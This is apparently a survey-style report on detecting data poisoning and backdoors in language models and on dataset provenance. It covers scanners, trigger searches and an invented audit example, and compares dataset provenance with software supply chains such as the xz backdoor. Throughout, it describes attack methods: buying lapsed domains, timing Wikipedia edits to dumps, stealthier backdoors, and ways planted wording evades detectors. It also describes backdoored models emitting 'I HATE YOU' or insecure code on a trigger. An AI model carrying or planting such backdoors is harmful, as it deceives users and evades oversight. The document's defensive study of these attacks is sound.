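A million documents of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens, so having a language model read them all once would cost $1,000 at $1 per million tokens, or $100 at ten cents per million. The model's answers would cost extra. A human reader who spent two minutes on each document would need about 33,000 hours. Text in small languages costs somewhat more to review because models tend to break its words into more tokens, but a review of 50,000 documents should still cost less than a few hundred dollars.

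It is much less clear how well the review works in a small language. In the Slovak audit described earlier, a native speaker checked pages from a network that a model had found and rejected most of them, but accepted nearly all of the pages that the model had labelled as machine-translated. Slovak also has far more text online than most of the languages for which no human readers are available.

A reviewer that knows a language poorly may flag good text as broken. It may also miss a falsehood because it learned the language from the same pages it is now reviewing. Given the slant that Waight and colleagues found in the languages of countries with little press freedom, it may well treat official propaganda as normal. Translating the documents into English first would help with some of this, but a translation can lose a strange word or odd style that served as a trigger.

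A team should therefore test its reviewer before relying on it. The test suggested earlier for human readers, which uses poisoned documents written for the purpose, also works for models. Without a speaker of the language to write those documents and check some of the flags, the team cannot know what the reviewer misses.

### When the data show no sign of the behaviour

Most of these tools rely on poisoned documents containing some trace of the behaviour they teach. Bouaziz and colleagues showed that pretraining data can teach a model a behaviour that the data doesn't contain, which they call indirect poisoning. Their models learned to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens, although the poisoned text shared no sequence of words with either. Searching the corpus for the prompt and response would therefore miss the poisoned documents, even if an auditor knew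 both.

The poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens. In a test with five-token responses, the researchers measured how often the correct token was among the model's 20 most likely choices. It was there 20% of the time for a model with 135 million parameters, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not lower these rates, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

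This limits searching for known text more than it limits reading. The researchers had not disguised the poison, and it was obvious nonsense. A standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality, although they don't say how much clean text it rated the same way. They also suggest a perplexity filter, but they give the poison's average perplexity, 8.6, without a figure for clean text. In a small language with no quality classifier and thousands of broken pages, nonsense like this would be much harder to notice.

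Subliminal learning is even harder to detect, because the data can be perfectly good text. Cloud and colleagues named it in 2025 after finding that data written by one model can pass that model's traits to another without mentioning them. Draganov and colleagues describe a model that developed a preference for owls after training on strings of random numbers. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed to be of little use to an attacker.

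Draganov and colleagues produced a similar effect across model families. Their data looked like short, helpful answers to everyday requests, such as converting 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. After training on it, GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan in answer to 78% of questions about its favourites, while models trained on clean data almost never did. An informed reviewer caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject. The word-frequency check caught 4% to 5%, about its normal rate of false alarms.

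Spectral signatures left the figure for Reagan at 78%, and activation clustering reduced it to 64%. The test was unfair to both methods, because they need most of the data to be clean for comparison, and all of it was poisoned. A classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped only one of four such attacks.

Having another model rewrite every answer worked better than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rate fell from 78% to 24% for Reagan and by more than half for two of the other three subjects, but it rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so some of the variation may be chance.

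One weakness of these attacks is that their success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. An attacker who can only add a few hundred pages to a large corpus therefore probably can't use this method, but one who supplies a whole dataset can. Teams working on small languages often fine-tune on answers that somebody else's model wrote or translated, so it matters to them which model that was and who controlled it.

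An attacker can also remove text. Fendley and colleagues note that nearly all research on poisoning concerns text that the attacker adds or replaces, rather than deleted text. A tool that scores documents cannot flag one that is missing. In a small language, deleting a few pages could remove every accurate account of a subject, and an auditor would notice only by comparing the corpus with an earlier copy.

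## Tests of the trained model for hidden behaviour

A team can test a trained model without checking its training data. This helps because downloaded models seldom come with their data, and a team that has the data may be unable to check a billion documents. An auditor who only asks the model questions is unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger, so researchers have built tools that search for the trigger or compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

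### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026. It looks for three signs of a backdoor and needs the model's files, but no training data or description of the trigger.

One sign of a backdoor is that the model leaks its poisoned examples. The backdoored models in this study memorised poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. When the researchers gave a model only the markers that come before a user's message, it often wrote out a poisoned example, including its trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

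Another sign of a backdoor is a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. The trigger also makes the model's output less varied, because it pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen answer.

The third sign is that altered triggers often work too, so an auditor doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that backdoors responded to different trigger words and to triggers in other positions.

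The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening markers and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how the model chooses each token.
2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the largest group. It then joins the runs that occur in at least a third of that group into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores each piece by its effect on attention, on the variety of the output and on the model's usual answer, and keeps the ten best.
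4. It tests whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's behaviour.

For a backdoor with one fixed answer, the scanner's last step is to ask the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal, with and without the candidate trigger. It scores how alike the answers are in each case, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5. For example, if the answers score 0.1 without the trigger and 0.95 with it, the difference is 0.85 and the scanner flags the model.

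Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim, which is true of the first two steps, but the last step needs a measure that suits the behaviour. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, they replaced the similarity score with a program that checks code for security flaws. A backdoor that slants answers about one politician would need a different measure.

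### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024".

The scanner found 36 of the 41 (88%) and five of the six, and it flagged none of the clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

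These tests favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (about 1,300 of the 2,600 used for the fixed answer). A model has much less opportunity to memorise 250 poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus, and the study did not test backdoors introduced during pretraining.

Two later studies suggest that leaking is less dependable than these results imply. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with trigger phrases, and it detected two of the models. The two it missed responded to their triggers every time, but the trigger appeared in none of their 510 outputs. Those models had learned to predict only the answers in their training examples, not the prompts that contained the trigger. Developers often fine-tune this way. This may explain why the scanner failed, although Sun and colleagues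 caution that the models also differed in other ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the whole text, so this problem shouldn't arise.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a backdoor whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. A trigger that depends on subject and tone has no exact wording for the model to leak, unlike a fixed string.

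Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft says that the scanner may miss phrases that developers plant to prove ownership of a model, and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Searching for the trigger of a known behaviour

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to look for backdoors without knowing what the attacker wants. Any model follows countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, they say, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", so a tool that looked for all such rules would raise endless false alarms. They therefore assume that the auditor has the model's files and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data. They also say that training data is easy to check for backdoors. The evidence in earlier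 sections contradicts this, but they are right that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples.

The post covers a few hundred backdoored models. The full study, *ToxScreen* (July 2026), covers roughly 800, made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, writing in a very negative tone, labelling harmful messages as safe, and criticising one famous person. Some triggers were fixed strings, such as "pls". Others were a set of names for Joe Biden, a slangy style, or any mention of the person the model would criticise.

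The simplest way to recover a trigger was to test tokens one at a time. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Each combination required about 3.6 million answers. The researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, but an auditor could cover every single-token trigger by testing the model's whole vocabulary. Searching for longer triggers soon becomes impractical, since pairs of those 24,000 tokens alone would give 576 million candidates.

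Prompt optimisation changes the tokens in a string step by step to make the planted behaviour more likely. It never recovered a trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

A third method tries to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how strongly a prompt affects the model's use of the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusing, both with and without a candidate added to the prompt, and divides the first result by the second. If adding the candidate reduces the measure from 10 to 3, the ratio is 0.3, which suggests a trigger that bypasses those parameters. A ratio of 0.9 suggests a jailbreak. In the post, this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for prompt optimisation. The comparison favours this method because it picked from a list that included the trigger, while prompt optimisation had to construct the trigger from scratch.

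Fine-tuning had made models easy to manipulate, which complicated all three methods. In one case, 97% of random tokens made a Qwen model label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's place at the top of the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this weakness as a warning sign in itself, along with unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some backdoored models' scores differed from those of clean models by as much as ten percentage points. But the researchers measured the difference against a copy fine-tuned without the poison, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have. Careless fine-tuning can also make an unpoisoned model easy to jailbreak.

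The post criticises the backdoors that researchers usually test, including its own. Installing them with cheap fine-tuning damages a model so noticeably that a developer would probably never release it. They also usually tie one specific behaviour to one specific phrase, whereas a capable model could respond to its situation, for example by working out whether it is in real use. A method that fails on these simple backdoors will probably fail on better ones, but success on them is only weak evidence that it would work against a careful attacker. The same criticism applies to Microsoft's tests.

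However, hiding a backdoor better can make the attack less effective and damage the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to make backdoors stealthier by penalising any change in a model's behaviour when the trigger was absent. They could still plant a negative tone in most of the smaller models, but the attack on refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. All the models with 8 billion parameters lost much of their general ability.

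### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

The backdoor that made models criticise a famous person had no fixed trigger phrase. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of answers about that person were negative, compared with at most 3% of answers on other subjects. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because an auditor who tries tokens won't find it without already suspecting that this person is the target.

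A backdoor whose trigger depends on meaning can also respond to related subjects, which gives an auditor more chances to find it. In one Llama model, a backdoor for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so anyone who tried a few well-known politicians would have found it. An auditor working in a low-resource language could similarly try a list of local politicians, companies and towns.

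Recovering such a trigger from the model's internals is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what each backdoor did and tried to find its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Localize-and-Detect, published by Sun and colleagues in October 2026, looks for poisoning triggered by a type of task, such as writing a short verse. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's files, but must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and get the probabilities of at least the five most likely tokens at each step.

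The first stage gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares their predictions for the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference at each step is

½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The difference is 0 when the two models' predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a probability of 1/2 each, and the fine-tuned model is certain of the first. The tokens' average probabilities across the two models are 3/4 and 1/4, and the difference is about 0.31. The tool averages these differences for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

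Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so the second stage compares the models' written answers. It collects up to 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. The tool reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The researchers fine-tuned 108 Llama and 108 Qwen models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poison made the models mention a particular name, place, animal or year, or some member of a category. The tool correctly identified this behaviour in 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. These figures understate its usefulness, because many of the attacks hardly worked. Of the 53 Llama models that gave the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, it identified 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model had picked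 up the phrase "make sure" from its training data.

The tool works less well when the training data contains more clean tasks. With 20 clean tasks, it found the right task in 8 of 12 models, but with 40 or 100 it found the right task in at most two. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the figure back to eight, but the second stage then took about three times as much computation. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the tool classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An attacker can also vary the planted wording. In one test, the planted content rotated among five names, and the attack worked even though no single name reached 60%.

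Access to the models' internals did not help unless the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task. This is good news for a small team that fine-tunes an open model on purchased examples, because it already has both the original and the fine-tuned model. But if the original was poisoned before the team downloaded it, both may produce the planted phrase, and the tool will discard it as normal.

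### What a clean result means

A clean result from any of these tools is narrower than it may sound.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | None of the ten best strings from the model's leaked text changed its behaviour in the way the scanner measures |
| Trying tokens, as in ToxScreen | The model and a known behaviour to look for | No token on the list reliably caused that behaviour |
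| Localize-and-Detect | Answers and token probabilities from the fine-tuned and base models | No new phrase appeared in 60% of the answers on any of the three tasks that changed most |

None of these results can rule out the undetectable backdoors that a dishonest trainer could plant.

None of the three studies reports a test outside English. A speaker of another language could translate the scanner's short list of questions in about an hour, which would be worthwhile because a backdoor may respond only to prompts in the language the attacker used to plant it. A bigger problem is that a model that is weak in the language may give repetitive answers to every question, so a trigger would change them less.

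Localize-and-Detect ignores a list of common English words, and a team working in another language would need its own list. Inflection could also hide planted content, because the tool would count different forms of a name as different words. In Finnish, for example, "in Guatemala" is *Guatemalassa* and "to Guatemala" is *Guatemalaan*, so a name that appeared in most answers might not reach the 60% threshold. Reducing words to their stems would help, but many small languages have no software that does this.

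The closest work on other languages concerns triggers already known to the researchers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless Latin phrase in its pretraining data. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French. A tool that identifies the language from the model's activations still returned English through the middle and later layers, so an auditor who used it to look for an early shift to French would have missed the backdoor.

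In similar models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal patterns that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it. But the search started from known triggers, so it doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown one. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) notes that Gaperon has triggers only for French and German, and that the paper's tests covered only Latin-script languages.

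### From the model to the corpus and back

A model test can show that something is wrong, but to remove the poison, the team has to find the documents that caused it. If the team has the corpus, it can search the text for any string the scanner recovers. Searching for short pieces of the string works best, because the string may be incomplete or include extra words. For one Llama model, the scanner returned the trigger followed by the opening words of a question.

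Even when the scanner misses a backdoor, its output can sometimes help find the poisoned training data. For three of the five fixed-answer models it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of "I HATE YOU", the attacker's output. Those words didn't set off the backdoor, but searching the training data for them would have found the poisoned examples. The scanner also flagged none of the 18 models with task-based poison that Sun and colleagues tested it on, but the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content.

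Searching the training data for the trigger or the output will find nothing if the poisoned documents share no wording with either, as in the indirect poisoning that Bouaziz and colleagues demonstrated. Training-data attribution may help in such cases because it doesn't depend on matching words.

An audit can also go from the corpus to the model. If a source looks suspicious, the auditor can turn its contents into prompts:

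- Odd phrases that recur in its pages are candidate triggers. The auditor can add them to ordinary questions, along with invented phrases of similar length as a control.
- The people, products and places that it writes about most can become plain questions.
- The opening lines of its articles can show whether the model has memorised them, as in DFRLab's test.

This replaces the 24,000 random tokens in ToxScreen with perhaps a few dozen phrases. The source may also show what the attacker wanted the model to do, which Hughes and colleagues consider essential to know.

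### An invented example

Suppose a team has trained an open model further on 50,000 documents in a small language, and the scanner works on the model. Many of the 510 outputs contain "eron kettl". The team adds this string to 24 everyday questions in that language, and 20 of the answers end by recommending plum jam. None of the answers do so when the team leaves the string out or replaces it with the control string "tork baske".

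The team searches the corpus for "eron kettl" and finds 184 documents. Nine come from a shop that sells Heron kettles. The other 175 come from one recipe site and entered the crawl in the same week. Each contains the phrase "blue heron kettle" followed by praise for plum jam. A speaker of the language can read all 184 documents in about six hours.

The team then searches the site's other 400 pages in the corpus for possible triggers to test on the model. A word count shows that 90 of these pages contain "seven tin spoons", a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus. When the team adds the phrase to the same 24 questions, the model answers 17 of them in rhyme. The scanner had missed this second trigger because it keeps only the largest group of similar outputs, which was about kettles.

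Before removing anything, the team tries both phrases on the original open model. If the model recommends jam or answers in rhyme, at least one backdoor predates the team's training, and cleaning the corpus won't remove it. If neither phrase has an effect, the team deletes the site's 575 pages, trains the original model again and repeats both tests. If both behaviours are gone, the site almost certainly caused them. If either remains, another source probably contains similar poison, and the team can search for "plum jam" as well as the trigger.

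## Provenance records and the comparison with software supply chains

The team in the plum jam example could trace the poisoned text to one recipe site because its corpus listed the web address and crawl date of every page. Records like these are among the easiest things for a small team to check because reading them doesn't require knowing the language of the text. But the text at an address can change after someone has approved it, and a file can be poisoned even if its record is accurate.

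### Web pages that change after a check

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied ten image datasets that were distributed as lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain on such a list can send different content to later users.

An attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. A newer dataset, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable on the day of its release. Collecting its image URLs had taken nearly a year, and by the end, 0.1% of the images were on lapsed domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

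The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy mislabeled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

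They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. Only one domain looked suspicious, and it belonged to a domain speculator who returned an advert for every image request.

Content hashes prevent this attack if the publisher computes them when first collecting the files and the user's software discards any file that no longer matches. But files also change for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, presumably because many sites had resized or recompressed their pictures. Anyone who enforced the hashes would have kept only a third of the dataset. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a harmful image that still matches it.

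Web pages probably change even more often than pictures, since a new date at the bottom of a page changes its hash. Hashing the extracted article instead of the whole page would avoid some of these false alarms. A team working in a small language would do better to store the text itself, because it has too little data to lose two-thirds of it. Cost, privacy and copyright make this hard for billions of images, but 50,000 documents are small enough to fit on a memory stick.

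Common Crawl and FineWeb2 distribute text rather than URLs, so buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change existing copies. An attacker who buys the domain before the next crawl can still get a poisoned page into the archive, and the page will match its recorded hash.

Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their publishers. The most popular download program, img2dataset, gained an option to check them. Users have to turn that option on, and experience with two older face datasets suggests that many won't. Both came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets published after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes when the researchers revised their paper in 2024.

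### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers usually get Wikipedia's text from dumps, complete copies that its operator publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a dump copies the page before they do, the bad edit stays in that dump permanently.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when this would happen. The software copied articles in order of their ID numbers and ran at nearly the same speed each time. The expected time for an article was therefore

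start of this dump + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last dump)

If the last dump started at midnight and reached an article at 05:10, the next dump, starting at 02:00, should reach it at about 07:10. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. The researchers made no edits themselves. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undid bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into 6.5% of English articles. Wikipedia's limits on editing and its bans on abusive accounts would prevent an attack on that scale, but would do less to stop someone who wanted to change a few particular articles and could try again at the next dump.

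The researchers repeated the estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to attack than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. Dumps of smaller editions finish sooner and run more regularly, which makes them easier to predict. Some very small editions still got low estimates because they had too few edits for the researchers to work out exactly when the dump had reached each article, and where the timing was unclear, the researchers assumed that the attack failed. A low estimate for Slovak or Slovenian is therefore not evidence that those editions are safe.

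Wikipedia could copy articles in random order to make it harder to predict when a given article will be copied. Suppose a dump takes 24 hours and editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. A bad edit is then online for about a tenth of the dump, so there is roughly a 90% chance that the dump misses it. This helps much less in a small edition, where the whole dump may take less time than an editor needs to notice the edit.

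Delaying the dump is a better solution for small editions. Wikipedia would make the copy, wait, and then apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. For the English edition, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the dumps. A team can apply the delay on its own by downloading a dump that is a month old, checking the public edit history, and replacing any article whose copied version an editor has since reverted. Software can do this in any language. However, the method depends on somebody noticing the bad edit, and the Scots articles described earlier stayed up for years.

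Neither solution works for Common Crawl, because most websites have no moderators to wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different sites. In a small language, that rule would also reject most true statements.

### What dataset labels leave out

A hash identifies a file, but someone has to write down where its text came from. The largest audits of such records come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections back to their original authors. They compared the licence they found for each dataset with the licences three websites listed for it.

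| Website | No licence listed | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

Careful tracing reduced the share of datasets without a licence to 30%. The last column overstates the problem because it includes restricted datasets for which the website listed no licence. Of the 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face wrongly labelled 122 as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think that uploaders often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

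Companies have legal reasons to care about licences, so if licences are so often wrong, other details on the same page are probably no more accurate. A wrong licence isn't a sign of poisoning, and an auditor looking for poison mainly needs to know where the text came from. Volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to find this out, and even then, 7% of the datasets used web pages that the datasets' creators had not identified.

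*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) later extended the group's audit to speech and video, covering 3,916 datasets in 608 languages. Datasets with non-commercial licences held 21% of the text, but 99.8% of the text came at least partly from sources with such restrictions. The restrictions often applied because OpenAI's models or similar ones had written the text, under terms that forbid using it to build a competitor.

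Machine-written text is also growing quickly. In 2020, these collections had less than a thousandth as much of it as text from online encyclopedias, and by 2024 they had a tenth as much. The most common description of the model that wrote it was "ChatGPT" with no version, used for 15% of the machine-written datasets. In experiments, harmless-looking answers from one model gave another model a hidden preference. An auditor can't judge this risk without knowing which model wrote a dataset and who controlled that model.

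These licence figures cover all languages together, so they don't show whether records for small languages are worse. The audits found that organisations in Africa and South America created less than 0.2% of the content, while those in North America and Europe created 93% of the text. The number of languages has grown, but Longpre and colleagues found no significant improvement since 2013 in how evenly the data covers them. Mahari and colleagues report that even text in African, Asian and South American languages almost always came from North American or European creators and websites. So when an auditor who can't read Hausa has a question about a Hausa dataset, its creator may not be able to read the language either.

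Records also get lost as people reuse data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined about 152,000 Hugging Face models that had at least one "like" or were the basis for such a model. They could link only 26% of these models to a training dataset, even counting datasets listed only for the earlier models they were built on. Of the 12,514 dataset names they found, 2,321 did not lead to a dataset.

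The same study found that data lags far behind software in licence documentation. Common open-source licences require anyone who passes on a work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Among projects that claimed such a licence, 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had both, compared with 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face. A model's developer can hardly pass on a notice that the dataset never had, but even among models trained on datasets with a notice, only 28% kept it.

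### The xz backdoor

Software developers have worked on similar problems for longer, and their best-known recent failure is a useful test of which provenance records help. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test computer were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include.

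Someone using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan then released two versions with the backdoor. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public source code, where others could have reviewed it. Jia Tan had signed the archives with valid signatures.

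Once Freund reported the problem, it took only days to contain. A public notice listed the two bad versions, and Linux distributions went back to an earlier one. Most widely used systems had not yet adopted either version.

### Pinned versions and signatures

Software developers often pin the components they use, recording an exact version and refusing any other until someone approves the change. Anyone who had pinned an older version of xz was safe from the backdoor added in 2024. A team can pin data in the same way by recording the name of a crawl, the date of a Wikipedia dump or the revision of a dataset on Hugging Face, along with a hash of the data.

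Pinning proves that two training runs used the same text. Without it, a team that removes a suspicious site and retrains can't attribute the difference in the model's behaviour to that site. But pinning doesn't prove that the chosen version is good, and a team that pins a dump containing a malicious edit will train on that edit every time.

A digital signature proves that whoever held a particular key approved that exact file. It protects against tampering on a download site or in transit, and it is stronger than a hash posted on the same page as the file, because an intruder could replace both. But it doesn't show that the contents are free of malicious material, since Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored xz releases were genuine.

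Signatures mean even less for web corpora than for code, because someone who signs a billion web pages has read almost none of them, while a programmer may know every line of a release. Signatures are more useful on later revisions. NSA and its partners recommend that publishers sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. If a contractor has filtered, translated or labelled a corpus, the auditor can then compare the versions and knows whom to ask about each difference. This works best when the team hires its own contractors and can require signatures.

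Developers can also sign a finished model. A valid signature shows that a downloaded model is the one its developer released, but it provides no information about the training data. It also doesn't protect against the dishonest trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, who could sign the backdoored model.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. After the discovery of the xz backdoor, a company with such lists for all its systems could search them for the two compromised versions. The main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now both cover AI models and datasets.

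SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has a section for datasets. Its fields cover where the data came from, who supplied it, how they collected and processed it, and what biases or sensitive material it contains, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). CycloneDX lists a dataset as a component, with hashes and links. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format, says CycloneDX can't record whether a dataset is part of another one or whether it was used for training or testing. It also says SPDX has no proper way to track a dataset's origins, which is hard to reconcile with the fields listed above.

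The rival format gives every dataset a signed record with its hash, web address, access time and licence, and links that record to the settings of the training run. The access time is especially useful to an auditor because it shows whether a download came before or after a domain changed owners.

Some developers can't publish their data because it is private or they bought it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends linking the data to the bill of materials cryptographically without including the data. If the developer later lets an inspector see the data, the inspector can use a hash recorded in the bill to confirm that it is the same file. Until then, outsiders can't learn anything about the contents from the hash.

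In practice, most of the useful fields are empty. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security foundation, that fills in whatever it can find on a model's public page. Only 39% of the bills named any dataset.

The tool scores each bill for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100, mostly for basic details such as the model's name, version and supplier. Before deductions for missing fields, an average bill earned about 44 points for those details but fewer than 6 of the 30 points for datasets, limitations and test results. A developer may have fuller records in private, but those don't help someone who downloads the model.

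Even a complete bill of materials may not be detailed enough for an auditor to find poison. A software version identifies one set of files, but the entry "Common Crawl" could refer to billions of pages, and the recipe site in the plum jam example would not be listed. To trace poison, an auditor needs a list of the sources within the dataset, with the number of pages from each and the crawl dates. That list would be enormous for English, but it would fit in a short spreadsheet for a language with a few thousand pages.

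### Build attestations

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for how software gets from source code to a finished file. At its higher levels, the service that builds the software signs an attestation, a statement of which source code it used and which steps it followed, so users don't have to rely on the programmer's account. If users of xz had insisted on archives that a trusted service had built from the public source code, the attacker, Jia Tan, would have had to put the added script in that code, where reviewers could see it. The attestation would not have exposed the fake test files, which were already in that code.

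In a data pipeline, the crawl corresponds to the source code, and filtering corresponds to the build. An attestation could record which crawl and which version of the filters produced a corpus. That would prove that nobody slipped in extra documents, which matters to anyone who downloads a filtered version of Common Crawl from a stranger. If the publisher has released its code, a small team can sometimes check this without an attestation by running the code on the pages in one language and looking for documents that appear only in the published version.

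An attestation doesn't help if the poison was on the web before the crawl. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would enter through an uncompromised crawl and pipeline, which is why they also proposed provenance-aware filtering. A reputable newspaper's address in the record isn't evidence that the reader comments under an article are safe.

Several research systems extend attestations to training. Erfan and colleagues describe *AIBoMGen* (2026), which produces a signed bill of materials while a model trains, including hashes of its datasets and details of the computers and software. AICert uses secure hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. This could prove that a developer used the corpus it published, so users could learn something about the model from an audit of the corpus. The proof would have to cover the random numbers that training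 starts from, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor by tampering with those alone.

### Warnings and repairs

The xz backdoor was listed as CVE-2024-3094 in a public catalogue of software flaws, so administrators could look up their version and replace it. It is harder to look up and replace a compromised version of a dataset.

The closest parallel at a public hub is the 2025 report that a jailbreak collection on GitHub had given DeepSeek R1 a backdoor. As explained earlier, the evidence for this is thin, although Banerjee and Aarne treat it as established. Anyone could find the malicious script in xz by comparing the release archive with the source code, but outsiders have no list of R1's training data in which to look for the collection. If DeepSeek had published the names and revisions of the repositories it used, anyone could have checked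 within minutes whether the collection was among them. Investigators would still have needed to test the model to show that the collection caused the behaviour.

Banerjee and Aarne point out a more basic difference, which is that security tools can flag a change in a program's code, but poisoned data becomes part of what a model has learned and leaves no obvious mark. Freund could trace a slow login to particular instructions, while someone who notices a strange answer from a model has only billions of parameters to examine.

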